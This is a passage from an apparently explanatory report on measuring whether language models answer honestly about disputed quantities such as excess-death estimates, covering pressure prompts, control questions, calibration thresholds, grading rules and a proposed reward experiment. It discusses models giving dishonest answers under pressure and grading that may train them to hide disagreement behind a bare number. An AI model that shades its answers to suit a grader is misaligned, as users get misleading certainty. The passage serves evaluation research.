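Only the last pattern is good evidence of dishonesty. Even then, the researchers would have to check that the pressure prompt didn't change what the model believed. For this reason, Ren and colleagues avoided prompts with claims of new evidence. A prompt such as "experts now agree on 14.9 million" might persuade an honest model.

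The test also needs settled quantities as controls, to catch models that report disagreement where there is none or give wide ranges for everything. With 50 disputed quantities, the percentage of cases in which a model names both bodies would have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

Stating the penalty would also test calibration. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing a model's accuracy and error rates across several confidence thresholds. If the prompt tells the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right. For a disputed quantity, the evaluator would have to define "right" in advance, for example as a range that contains both bodies' central estimates.

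The researchers should then grade the saved answers under several rules, because the choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as the previous section's examples show. Suppose one model beats another under the containment rule but loses under the interval score, and both list the same estimates when asked for sources. The difference in scores then comes from how the models answer rather than from the information they have.

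A model that names IHME when asked for sources may not have recalled IHME's estimate when it answered the plain question. If the model's reasoning is visible, the researchers can check whether it considered both estimates before reporting one, but developers often hide this reasoning.

Researchers also can't learn where a habit came from through prompts alone. They need to train copies of the same model with different rewards and give each copy the same questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes part of such an experiment, which varies the size of the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The next step would be to reward one copy with the interval score and another with the containment rule, then ask both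 the plain question about excess deaths. If only the second copy answered with a bare number, that would be direct evidence that grading can cause the habit.
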